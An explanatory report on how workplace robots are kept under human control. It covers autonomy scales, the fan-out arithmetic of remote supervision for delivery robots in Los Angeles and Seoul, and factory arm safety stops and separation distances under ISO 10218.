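# The control dilemma for workplace robots: acting alone and staying under human control

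## Why useful robots are hard to control: the problem and its terms

A workplace robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves tools, goods or itself to do a job in place of people or alongside them. Robots carry shelves through warehouses, lift parts off production lines and hold workpieces while someone assembles them. Conventional robots mostly work in cages, away from staff, but Eurofound (2024), the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions, describes a newer kind with sensors that allow closer work with people. Employers want robots because they can do a task without someone directing each movement. That independence also makes it harder for the people nearby to limit, correct and stop them when they want to.

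Researchers on the *Robots at Work* project at TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, describe a dilemma in which people try to control a technology that is useful to them precisely because it can act on its own. The project has consulted employees, employers, trade unions and politicians, among others.

A robot that brings shelves from a warehouse's storage area to the packing tables could be designed to stop before every move and wait for a worker's approval. This would keep the worker in control, but approving moves would take up the worker's whole day, so the robot would save no labour. It could instead be designed to work without asking for approval and to accept no instructions once it has set off. It would then keep the packers supplied through the night, but nobody could keep it out of an aisle where a colleague was kneeling to mend a rack.

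In the 1970s, engineers drew a scale from one of those two to the other, and people still use it to place real robots.

### Autonomy by degrees

Autonomy here means how long and in what range of situations a robot can do its task without human instruction. A robot that can cross an empty warehouse unaided for hours, but needs help whenever a pallet blocks the aisle, has autonomy for a long time but in a narrow range of situations. A machine can also run by itself and have little autonomy. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, uses a US Department of Defense distinction between automatic systems, which follow a path someone else has laid down and correct small deviations from it, and autonomous systems, which find their own way to a goal.

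The best-known scale comes from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. (Direct steering of this kind is teleoperation.) Their ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints the list, and it translates easily to the warehouse robot's choice of route:

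- At level 1 a worker plans the route without help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the computer offers all the possible routes, then a few, then a single one.
- At level 5 the robot drives the suggested route if the worker approves. At level 6 it drives unless the worker objects within a set time.
- At level 7 the robot drives first and always reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 9 only if its own program selects the event for a report.
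- At level 10 the computer settles everything and takes no account of the worker.

A robot that always asks is at level 5, and one that never asks is at level 10. The one-level step from 5 to 6 reverses the effect of silence. If a worker is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, a level 5 robot waits, while a level 6 robot goes ahead.

Sheridan and Verplank gave particular attention to supervisory control, an arrangement between the extremes in which a person sets goals and watches while the robot carries out the steps. For example, to have an underwater arm remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guides the gripper to the nut once, sets the strength of the grip and starts a program. The arm gives the nut half a turn, pulls, and measures the resistance. If the nut still holds, the arm lets go, returns to its first position and turns again. Once the nut comes free, the program ends and control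 returns to the operator. The operator doesn't command the individual turns, but does choose the nut and the grip, and can take the control stick or press a stop button at any moment.

A single level of automation poorly describes a robot arm that turns by itself but leaves the choice of action to an operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far to automate each. Their scheme distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warehouse robot might scan the aisles and drive by itself while a dispatcher still chooses which shelf it fetches. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The worker who used to push the trolley now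 watches a screen, a different job that can go wrong in different ways.

### Why a single scale misleads

The four stages make the old scale finer. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the deeper problem is the assumption that each gain in automation reduces human control. He finds this assumption in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars, and admits that he made it in his own textbook. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the old scale's levels, which he helped invent, had been "taken more seriously than were expected". A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged them unproductive as a basis for planning development.

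Shneiderman puts automation on one axis and human control on another, so a machine can score high on both. People who use lifts and cameras see themselves as operating these devices, although nearly everything inside runs automatically. An airbag rightly scores high on automation and low on control, because no driver could react in time. A design can also have too much automation or too much human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which uses the same framework, calls these failures over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing left out of the user manual and which the pilots had not learned to override manually.

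Shneiderman bases his case on examples and a view of good design, without measurements. His most persuasive examples come from orderly settings, such as a lift moving in a shaft, and a warehouse floor with people on it is much less orderly. He thinks people most need high automation and high control together for poorly understood tasks in changing surroundings, but in 2020 he placed that combination, for such tasks, at the frontier of research.

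Still, he is right that the trade-off does not always hold. The warehouse robot can pick any aisle it likes, but it cannot go faster than walking pace or enter the loading bay. An engineer would have to give one level of autonomy for its route and another for its speed. Limits are restrictions that people set before the robot starts work, such as a maximum speed or force, a permitted area, or a set of permitted tasks. An intervention is a human act that changes or stops what the robot is doing while it works. Oversight includes setting limits and intervening, as well as watching the robot and deciding whether to use it at all.

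### The logical part and the practical part

These terms divide the dilemma into two problems of unequal difficulty. The first is logical, and better engineering will not solve it. While a person dictates every step of a task, the robot has no autonomy in use for that task, whatever it could do on its own.

A robot can act alone even if people set limits on it or can stop it. It can choose its own route under a speed limit, or work alone until someone presses a stop button. Under the definition in the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, which Moniz quotes, an autonomous system governs itself "within programmed boundaries", and human operators supervise every such system at some level. Moniz objects that the word "supervision" needs closer examination, and it does, because someone may be called a supervisor without being able to see the robot.

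A practical problem remains even after the logical one is resolved. Limits on a robot reduce its output. Collaborative robots, which share a work area with people without a fence, are weaker, slower and shorter in reach than traditional factory robots, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA). They are limited in these ways to keep the risk to people small. A stop button helps only if someone is close enough to press it and notices in time that something is wrong. People pay less attention when they watch a machine that seldom fails, and they have less attention for each machine as fan-out rises. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can attend to without any of them standing idle. Employers also have a reason to reduce supervision, because a firm that has paid for independent robots gains little from their independence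 if it must also pay someone to watch each one full time.

A robot with less autonomy than promised can cause trouble too. Shneiderman cites the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule of thumb that robots in use always fall short of the autonomy their builders aimed for, which creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people who have to sort out the problem. A firm that plans for a robot that never needs help may have nobody free, or nobody trained, to step in when it gets stuck.

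### How closely people and robots work

How much these difficulties matter depends on what people and robots do together. EU-OSHA's 2022 policy brief *Advanced robotics and automation* distinguishes three forms of human-robot interaction.

In co-existence, a person and a robot meet briefly without a common goal, as when a transport robot passes a supervisor in a warehouse. The supervisor may know nothing about the robot, so safety depends mostly on limits that apply whether or not anyone acts.

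In cooperation, the person and the robot work towards the same result but on separate subtasks assigned in advance. For example, a robot might pick out parts and lay them ready for an assembly worker. Control here is partly about pace. EU-OSHA advises against work in which the robot sets the speed or the worker cannot interrupt.

In collaboration, which is closer still, the person and the robot act on the same object at the same time and adjust who does what as they go. EU-OSHA's example is a robot that helps a carer lift a patient. Stopping the robot halfway through the lift is a poor remedy because it leaves the patient suspended.

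Many robots called "collaborative" do not collaborate in this sense. EU-OSHA's *Automating physical tasks using AI-based systems in the workplace* (2023) found in its case studies of European workplaces that cooperation was the most common form and true collaboration was rare. OSHwiki, relying on the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, instead reports that most collaborative robots merely co-exist with the workers beside them. The difference may partly reflect labels, since the federation's category seems to include people and robots who work on the same product one after the other, which EU-OSHA could count as cooperation. Both sources agree that close joint work is rare.

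### Three questions and six parties

Identifying who controls what for a particular robot means asking who sets its limits before it works, who can intervene while it works, and who makes the deployment decision, which is the choice of whether, where and on what conditions to bring the robot into the workplace.

OSHwiki describes limits on a robot's speed, its distance from the operator and the force of any contact. Engineers store the maximum speed in the control system, either as a fixed figure or as one that varies with the distance to the operator. When a person comes too near, the robot's own safety system halts it, enforcing a limit that someone chose earlier. This is called a protective stop, and it happens without anyone intervening. An emergency stop is one that a person triggers, usually with a button. OSHwiki requires that the operator be able to stop the robot's movement with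 a single action.

Different firms leave the decision to deploy a robot to different people. At a Slovenian car-parts maker that EU-OSHA examined, management and the technology department decided to bring in a robot, and workers got to know it after the safety approvals. At a supplier's factory in Portugal, engineers and system developers chose the tasks and the technology before workers were involved. A third company, founded in Germany, lets workers ask for a robot at their own station and includes the works council, an elected employee body with legal rights to information, consultation or consent, in the project team. A worker may therefore be free to stop a robot at any moment but have had no say in the decision to bring it in.

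Moniz points out that a military chain of command makes it fairly simple to say who decides, whereas operators and users in a company differ in rank, training and experience. More parties are involved outside the company, and each can address only part of the problem.

The manufacturer decides what the robot can do, including its top speed, sensors and means of stopping, without knowing every building where it will work. The integrator, the firm or department that installs the robot and fits it to its tools and surroundings, does know the site. It can set the speed for a particular aisle or the distance for a particular workbench, but it normally then moves on to the next job. The employer usually makes the deployment decision. It also decides matters that no safety engineer controls, such as how many robots one person looks after, how fast the work goes and who may change the settings.

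Workers are present when something goes wrong and can press the stop button. They often know where trouble will start, but the employer or the law determines whether they are consulted beforehand. A union or works council can bargain over the conditions of deployment and, where the law requires its consent, delay deployment, but it cannot stop a moving robot arm. EU-OSHA wants its design principle of "human in control" to apply at this collective level as well as to the person standing next to the machine, and calls for designers, integrators, works councils and employees to learn from one another. The regulator can impose duties on every manufacturer and employer in its territory, including a duty to provide a stop button, but relies on people at the site to use it.

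## Delivery robots and the people who attend them

A delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries a meal or a bag of groceries along the pavement in a locked compartment. Each trip replaces one by a courier, so the firm saves labour only if people spend less time on the robot than the courier would have spent on the delivery. That depends mostly on how long the robot can run unattended and how long a person takes to help it when it can't continue.

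### The arithmetic of attention

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how these two times determine fan-out. They begin with a robot's effectiveness at each moment, such as how fast it nears its destination. Effectiveness tends to fall once the user turns to something else, because the robot meets an obstacle or wanders into a dead end. The time until it drops below an acceptable minimum is the neglect time, N. The time a person then needs to get the robot going again is I.

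Such a robot goes through a cycle of length N + I and takes up the fraction I / (N + I) of one person's time. The number of robots that person can attend to is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (N + I) / I

If a robot runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, its attendant has time to give five other robots 2 minutes each while it runs. The attendant can therefore handle six robots in all, a fan-out of 6. If the robot runs for only 1 minute and then needs 1 minute of help, the attendant has time for just one other, so fan-out is 2. With teleoperation, the time a robot runs alone (N) is close to zero, so one person can steer one robot.

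The wage cost of attending a robot for an hour is the hourly wage divided by fan-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026) reports that Serve Robotics, an American delivery-robot firm, pays $24 to $26 an hour to people who look after its machines at the depot and on the street. At $25 an hour, the costs are as follows.

| Robot runs alone for | Then needs help for | Robots per person | Wage cost per robot-hour |
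|---|---|---|---|
| almost no time | the whole trip | 1 | $25.00 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 | $12.50 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | $4.17 |
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 | $2.27 |

A robot that needs constant attention costs a full wage on top of the price of the machine, so it is worth little unless the person steering it earns much less than a courier. The first reductions in attention save the most. Having one person attend two robots instead of one saves $12.50 an hour for each robot, while doubling the unattended time from 10 minutes to 20 saves only $1.90.

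Halving the help time from 2 minutes to 1 would also raise fan-out from 6 to 11, because only the ratio of the two times matters. A clearer camera view can therefore raise fan-out as much as a more capable robot can, and Olsen and Goodrich advise designers to focus on shortening the help time. They also warn that a longer neglect time can be misleading. A robot that drives at half speed seems more autonomous because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its destination. A robot that accepted only instructions written in formal logic might run for a long time on each one, but writing them could take so long that the user would be worse off.

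Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used a slightly different measure, dividing the time a robot is active by the time a person spends on it. The two measures give the same result when the robot keeps working during the interaction, as a car keeps moving while the driver steers, but not when a delivery robot is stuck at a kerb and stands still until the person has finished helping it. In the example with 10 and 2 minutes, one person attends to six robots, but only five are moving at any moment.

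### Why the real figure is lower

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, but in practice they don't. Suppose two of the six robots stop at noon, one at a crossing and one behind a fallen scooter. The supervisor helps the first until 12:02 and the second until 12:04, so the second stands still for 4 minutes instead of 2. If a third stops at 12:01, it waits until 12:04 before anyone looks at it. The supervisor may have been idle at 11:50, but that spare time doesn't shorten these waits.

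Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of this loss. If both times vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes, following the exponential distributions of the standard model, about four of the six robots are moving on average, compared with five under the regular schedule. Roughly seven calls in ten come while the supervisor is busy with another robot, and the average wait before help begins is nearly 3 minutes. With three robots per supervisor, the wait falls to about 45 seconds, but the wage cost per robot doubles to $8.33 an hour. Supervisors need spare time to intervene quickly, and raising fan-out reduces that time.

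The supervisor must also understand a robot's situation before helping it. Olsen and Goodrich divide the help into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. A forward-facing camera may show a blocked pavement but not the cyclist coming up behind, so a supervisor who switches to that robot has to look around or rely on memory. They thought understanding the situation probably limited fan-out more than any other step, however capable the robots were. *FleetScape* (2026), which tested a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, suggests a much smaller role, estimating that this step took about 5 of the 38 seconds needed for a manual intervention. That estimate comes from pilot studies with drones, and a crowded pavement may take longer to understand than open air.

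Choosing which robot to attend to takes more effort as the fleet grows, so the value of I rises with fan-out. Software can rank the robots by need, but a ranking based on lack of progress would keep sending the supervisor back to a robot with a broken wheel.

People also step in sooner than they have to. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting robots run until they reached a goal or stopped making progress. These estimates were consistently too high because users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. Users also set short goals for robots they didn't trust with long ones. Both habits lower fan-out, but much of this is good supervision, since it is better to turn a robot away from a blocked alley than to rescue it from one.

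Measured fan-out is modest. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, it was 2.30 with a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 with one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's simulated robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight per person, and that the limit depends heavily on the task. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided four robots at once as they pushed objects through clutter. At the time limit of 5 minutes per scene, 20 scenes would take 25 minutes of the operator's time instead of 100. But planning took slightly longer, fewer attempts succeeded, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the operator.

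### Remote assistance at the delivery firms

The industry has moved down the table from remote driving to remote assistance, a form of supervisory control in which the person is somewhere else. Coco Robotics, a competitor of Serve, used to have remote drivers steer its robots for the whole trip, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Almost every firm now lets its robots drive themselves and has people step in only when necessary.

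Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes how remote supervisors monitor its fleet of over 2,000 pavement robots over the mobile network and by video. The supervisors help, for example, at road crossings or when a robot cannot get through on its own. In certain environments the robots can drive without a supervisor watching their movement, so one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Serve presents this as a cost advantage over competitors whose robots need remote operators. If a robot is damaged or its battery is too low to get home, a nearby staff member goes out to it.

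A robot's automatic braking overrides a supervisor's command if it would put the robot at risk of a collision. Serve argues that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. The argument is sound for a supervisor who has just switched to an unfamiliar street. The override also means that the manufacturer's limit takes precedence over the person who intervenes. Coco's robots have similar limits. WTOP's *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026) reports that they drive no faster than 5 miles an hour, deliver within a 2-mile zone, slow down as pedestrians come near and stop if someone gets too close.

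BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* reports that Serve does not disclose how many robots each supervisor handles or how often deliveries need remote help, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the formula. The Los Angeles Times also found companies reluctant to share their ratios of people to robots. Serve's headcount allows only a crude comparison. At the end of 2025 it had 380 employees, 49% of them in operations, or about 11 robots per operations employee. This figure is not a fan-out, because the robots are not all out at once and operations presumably includes people who never supervise remotely.

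Serve's accounts don't yet show that remote assistance has made pavement delivery cheap. In 2025 the company took in $2.7 million and lost $101.4 million, mainly because of its spending on research and development. Even its gross margin, which excludes that spending, was minus 302% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Barchart's *Serve Robotics Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026), so its direct costs were about four times its revenue. Those costs include far more than supervisors' wages, and a young fleet makes few deliveries to spread them over.

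Much of the help robots need is physical, so remote supervisors can't give it. The Los Angeles Times followed Serve's field staff in Los Angeles, who start before six in the morning by checking batteries and wiping sensors at a depot with 150 robots. During the day they free robots stuck on rough pavement, set fallen ones upright, and ring the doorbell when a customer doesn't come out. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, calls these "the kind of jobs that scale with the robots". If he is right, doubling the fleet would roughly double this part of the wage bill, regardless of how many robots each remote supervisor could watch.

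Passers-by give the robots some help at no cost to the firm. A robot without arms can't press the button that some crossings require for a green light, so its screen displays a request for passers-by to press it. Field staff go out only if nobody does.

### Two districts of Seoul

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work around delivery robots. Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul that had been state-supported test sites for at least 18 months. One is a central business district with the city's largest robot deployment. The other is a mixed residential and commercial area where more than 20 robots serve restaurants, flats and offices under a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that exempts them from traffic and privacy laws that would otherwise keep them off the streets.

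The two researchers walked beside robots to see what the robots encountered and who dealt with it. They interviewed field operators, as well as owners and staff from 15 participating businesses. They also held over 30 short street interviews with people who share the pavement with the robots, including delivery riders, street cleaners, building managers and residents. They sorted their notes and transcripts into themes. This method is good at uncovering work that company figures leave out, but it can't show how often that work occurs.

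Field operators followed the robots along their routes, though the robots appeared to travel by themselves. The operators usually wore casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They carried smartphones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed and deal with faults. In the morning they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. When a robot reached a customer's door, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer had trouble collecting the order.

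Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy", meaning "a performance of technological self-sufficiency maintained through invisible human labor". The staging included flags and large "autonomous driving" signs at the docking stations, where operators turned the robots' painted or lit-up eyes towards the passing crowd. The robots drove themselves part of the way, but the public could not see how much human help was ready a few steps behind.

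An operator who follows one robot all day has a fan-out of 1, even if the robot never needs help. A robot that can drive alone saves no labour until the firm trusts it enough to send the follower elsewhere. The firms in Seoul may have been starting to do this. One building's facility manager said that when he saw "a young guy following along" he assumed it was a test day, which suggests that on other days he saw robots with nobody behind them. These were also test sites, where a firm has good reason to keep someone close to the robot.

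The extra work for shops is harder to attribute to testing. Delivery riders come in and pick up the food, but a café owner said that with a robot he has to carry it outside and load it himself. Staff had to acknowledge the robot's arrival, enter preparation times and confirm deliveries in an app separate from the shop's till system. Riders can hang drinks on the handlebars when their box is full, but robots can't, so staff split large orders between several robots and called in extra ones with an "SOS" function in the app. Hot and cold dishes packed together ended up lukewarm.

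The delivery platform also recorded how quickly the shops got orders ready. If shop workers were slow by the platform's clock to open a robot's lid, the app kept beeping and they then got an automated call. One worker who was alone at the counter could not keep up with the alerts. Cheon and Shin compare the platform's records with software monitoring of workers at Uber and in Amazon's warehouses.

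Connecting the two computer systems could remove some of this work, but people will have to load the robots as long as the robots have no arms. The fan-out formula leaves out all of this work because it includes only the supervisor's time. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries an hour, and each takes a shop worker 2 minutes longer than handing the food to a rider. The shop then spends an extra 4 minutes an hour on each robot. In the example with 10 and 2 minutes, the supervisor spends 10 minutes an hour on each robot, so the shop would add 40% to the human time, and this extra time would not appear in the robot firm's accounts.

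Passers-by and street workers also spent time accommodating the robots. Robots honked or played a recorded request when people blocked their way, but drove silently around dogs, signs and boxes. A parcel courier moved his cart aside at lunchtime, when he knew two robots would come past. Many of these people liked the robots, and the riders did not see them as competitors. Some shop owners had their own reasons to take part, such as free publicity or fewer quarrels with riders. One found it "hard to say no" because the robot company's employees were regular customers.

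### Who gets to intervene

With remote assistance, the robot works alone most of the time, a person can still step in, and the firm needn't pay someone to walk behind it. For the firm, this is an improvement over both teleoperation and a robot that nobody can reach, though it may not resolve the dilemma.

Remote supervision works only while the robot is connected. Serve's field staff sometimes have to fetch robots that have driven into areas with poor network coverage, where a remote supervisor can't help. The robot must then rely on its built-in limits, so firms have good reason to make its brakes work without a supervisor. Even with a perfect connection, the supervisor may be busy with another robot.

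Remote assistance creates a deeper difficulty by giving the power to intervene to someone who isn't there. If a robot blocks a café door while a customer in a wheelchair is trying to get in, a worker who sees it knows at once what is wrong and how to fix it. The remote supervisor may see only a robot waiting for its order, which looks normal and triggers no call for help. In Seoul, the field operator had the controller that changed a robot's speed and route, while the shop worker had an app listing tasks. In Los Angeles, Serve's staff enter a code before they can steer a robot by hand.

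Firms have reasons to limit who can control their robots. For a time, people pushed over almost every Serve robot that crossed one Los Angeles junction, and delivery drivers in online forums recommend putting stickers over the sensors to disable the machines. A public stop button would make sabotage even easier. People near the robots still have some control. Anyone can stop a Coco robot by standing close enough to it, although this does not move it out of a doorway. In Seoul, some shop owners stopped accepting robot orders at the busiest times, deciding each lunchtime whether to use the robots. An employee working alone at the counter may not have the authority to make that decision.

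Cities have more control over delivery robots, and Engadget lists Chicago, San Francisco and Toronto among those that have restricted or banned them. A ban keeps robots from blocking the café worker's door, but it is far too broad a remedy when a robot only needs to move a metre.

Cheon and Shin suggest that robots display when someone is assisting them remotely, that authorities consider making operators publish how often people intervene and under what working conditions, and that sandbox schemes assess the extra work for participating shops. Published intervention rates would supply the figures missing from the fan-out formula. The café worker would still need a way to move the robot, so the shop's app could include a button to hold it or send it to a waiting place nearby, active only while the robot was at that shop. Passers-by could not misuse the button, and the firm would lose a few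 minutes' delivery time each time someone pressed it.

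## Factory robot arms: limits set before the robot moves

The most common industrial robot is a jointed arm on a fixed base that welds, lifts or loads parts by repeating a program. It can run for days without further instruction, but only in situations its programmers foresaw. It may also hit someone before anyone can react, since it can move 2 metres in the second a colleague might need to reach the stop button. People therefore do most of their controlling before the shift starts, when they decide where the arm may go, how fast it may move and what will stop it.

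### Fences, gates and stops

A fence is the simplest limit. While everyone is outside it, the arm can move as fast and push as hard as the job allows. Workers have to go in to clear a jam or change a tool, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that halts the robot when the gate opens. Openings for parts often have a light curtain, a row of light beams that halts the robot when something blocks one.

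Halts like these are protective stops, a normal part of production. The robot can go back to work once the worker has left, shut the gate and pressed a reset button outside. The emergency stop is a backup for when the normal protection fails. To undo it, someone has to release the button and then restart the robot separately.

An emergency stop has to end with the motors' power off. This is safe for an arm on a fixed base, but a walking robot might fall over. A protective stop may leave the power on and hold the arm still. This allows a quicker restart, but the safety system must keep checking that the arm hasn't moved. Stopping the arm doesn't free a person it has already pinned, because the brakes hold the arm in place, so rescuers need a way to move it without its motors.

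The usual procedure for repairs inside the fence is lockout. The worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch, so nobody can turn the robot on until that worker removes the lock. Teaching an arm new positions requires power, so robots also have a manual mode that limits their speed to 25 centimetres a second. The programmer holds a switch that stops the arm if they let go of the switch or squeeze it hard in a panic.

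### Four ways to work without a fence

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the rules for sharing an area with a robot arm. ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 supplement, gives detailed rules for collaborative work. Together, the two documents describe four methods for such work.

With monitored standstill, the robot works alone until someone enters the shared area. It then stands still with its motors on and resumes by itself when the person leaves. This suits a station where a worker loads a new part every few minutes, since the worker and the arm never move in the shared area at the same time.

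In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm by a handle near its tool, and the arm moves only while the worker holds down a switch. The motors carry the load, such as a car seat, but the worker decides where it goes, so the robot has no autonomy during this step.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while people are nearby, as long as it can always stop before they reach it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three zones around the arm. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner one.

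Power and force limiting is the only one of the four methods that allows a moving robot to touch someone. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that with this method, the robot's top speed depends on its mass and shape and on a table of the highest permitted forces and pressures. The limits are lower for the face than for the hand. A heavier arm has to move more slowly, since an arm with four times the moving mass carries the same energy into a collision at half the speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) works towards combining this method with separation monitoring, so that an arm could slow to a speed safe for contact, instead of stopping, when someone comes close.

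### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO revised its robot standard in 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition includes the requirements for collaborative work that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. It also drops the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a maker of industrial control equipment, the standard now refers to collaborative applications, which are robot uses that include at least one collaborative task.

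The wording changed because a robot's safety depends on how it is used. A light, rounded arm with a knife in its gripper is dangerous at any useful speed, while a large welding robot can share an area with people if scanners stop it in time. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the responsible working group advises against the word "cobot" because only the application can be collaborative.

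Other changes concern functional safety, the reliability of the parts of the control system that people's safety depends on. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists two robot classes with different functional-safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and rules on cybersecurity where it affects safety. For example, an intruder could change a robot's speed limit over the network. IDEC also lists a clause on local and remote control, which matters to anyone working inside a cell, the area that a robot and its equipment take up, because nobody elsewhere should be able to start an arm while a person beside it holds the control panel.

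The revision may change little in many manufacturers' robots. In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an expert says that robots would hardly have worked before without meeting one of the requirements the revision now spells out. The benefit, according to the expert, is that buyers can compare robots against the same stated baseline.

### Calculating a safe distance

Separation monitoring needs a minimum distance between person and robot. While the robot reacts and brakes, the person may keep walking towards it and the arm may keep moving towards the person. If the arm slows down evenly, the distance S is:

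S = h × (R + B) + v × R + v × B / 2 + M

Here h is the person's walking speed, v the robot's speed, R its reaction time and B its braking time. An arm that brakes evenly averages half its starting speed, which is why the formula divides by 2. The margins M allow for errors in measuring both positions and for how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and the margins come to 0.3 metres.

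| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s, braking in 0.3 s | Arm at 2 m/s, braking in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk during reaction and braking | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Arm's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's travel during braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

The arm brakes equally hard in both cases. Doubling its speed adds about a metre to the distance, so a circle with that distance as its radius covers three and a half times as much floor. A more cautious integrator could assume that the arm keeps its full speed until it halts, which would give distances of 1.34 and 2.82 metres.

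The person's walking accounts for at least half the distance. Most installations don't measure how fast people move, so the calculation assumes that everyone is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, even someone standing still and watching the arm.

Fast braking greatly shortens the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a widely sold light arm, with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stop within a tenth of a second. The figure omits the sensor's margins. It also combines a top speed of 5 metres a second with a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm braking evenly from that speed for a tenth of a second would travel 25 centimetres. A real cell would need considerably more room.

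### The cost in stops and output

A distance of 2.2 metres often reaches into an aisle, so the robot stops for people who aren't working with it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. In the cells they examined, a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The robot must stop when someone is in the inner field, and it slows in proportion to how close the person is in the outer field. If the inner field ended at 1.2 metres and the outer one at 2.2, the robot would run at half speed when someone stood 1.7 metres away.

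A faster arm needs a larger inner field unless it can brake harder, and a larger field causes more stops because people walk into it more often. Suppose the faster arm in the table makes a part every 30 seconds, 6 of them spent on fast movements, and each stop takes 20 seconds including the restart. If people walk into its 2.2-metre field 30 times an hour, it loses 10 minutes of that hour and makes 100 parts instead of 120. If it makes its fast movements at half the speed, each part takes 36 seconds. With a 1.2-metre field and 6 stops an hour, it then makes about 97 parts, so the faster setting is slightly better. If a third more people walk past, stops rise by a third at both speeds, and the faster setting makes about 93 parts an hour and the slower one 96.

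The best field therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the integrator sets up the cell. Bajrami and colleagues recorded people's positions with a camera over several shifts and replayed their paths against different possible fields. In one cell, the software proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation rules. Output rose by an average of 9% in the two factory cells they tested. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, the companies kept the underlying data confidential, and the paper describes no comparison cells.

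Adjusting the zones continuously as people move might save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Scalera and colleagues in which this cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. However, the laboratory system was given perfect information about where the person was, while in a factory, machines can block the camera's view of people. An error by the Fraunhofer camera could only produce a bad proposal, because a safety engineer had to approve any change. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell without that approval step.

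### Who sets each limit

Several parties supply the numbers in the distance formula. A standards committee chose the walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. The manufacturer determines how quickly the arm reacts and brakes. The integrator chooses the working speed and the scanner's position, and calculates the field from them. The employer then accepts or rejects the result in a risk assessment, a review of what could hurt people and whether the protection is enough. ISO standards are voluntary, though laws can give them force.

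The operator can usually start and pause the robot, choose among approved programs, slow it down and press the emergency stop. Changing the safety settings requires a password or key that few people have. An operator can therefore make the robot more cautious than its limits require, but not less. This protects colleagues from an operator who might loosen the limits to catch up on the day's target. It also means that a worker who sees the arm stop for every passing forklift can complain but can't redraw the field that triggers the stop.

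Employers are also often reluctant to redraw it. Any change to a safety arrangement that has already passed its acceptance test requires a new risk assessment, and Bajrami and colleagues found no further companies willing to try their system. They cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve, and two-thirds said safety data would help them with risk assessments. Only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already in operation.

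The same costs explain why some firms buy a robot designed to work without a fence and then fence it in or run it slowly. Callari, Curzi and Lohse (2025) interviewed 39 people in Europe for *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing*, including factory engineers, robot makers, a safety inspector and a trade union official. If a firm fits a sharp tool, the robot's safety certificate doesn't cover it, so the whole system must be assessed again. Sensors and certification add to the price of the arm. Firms also tend to start by giving the robot a complete task. One company's first robot took over dipping parts into molten solder, which removed the operator from the process.

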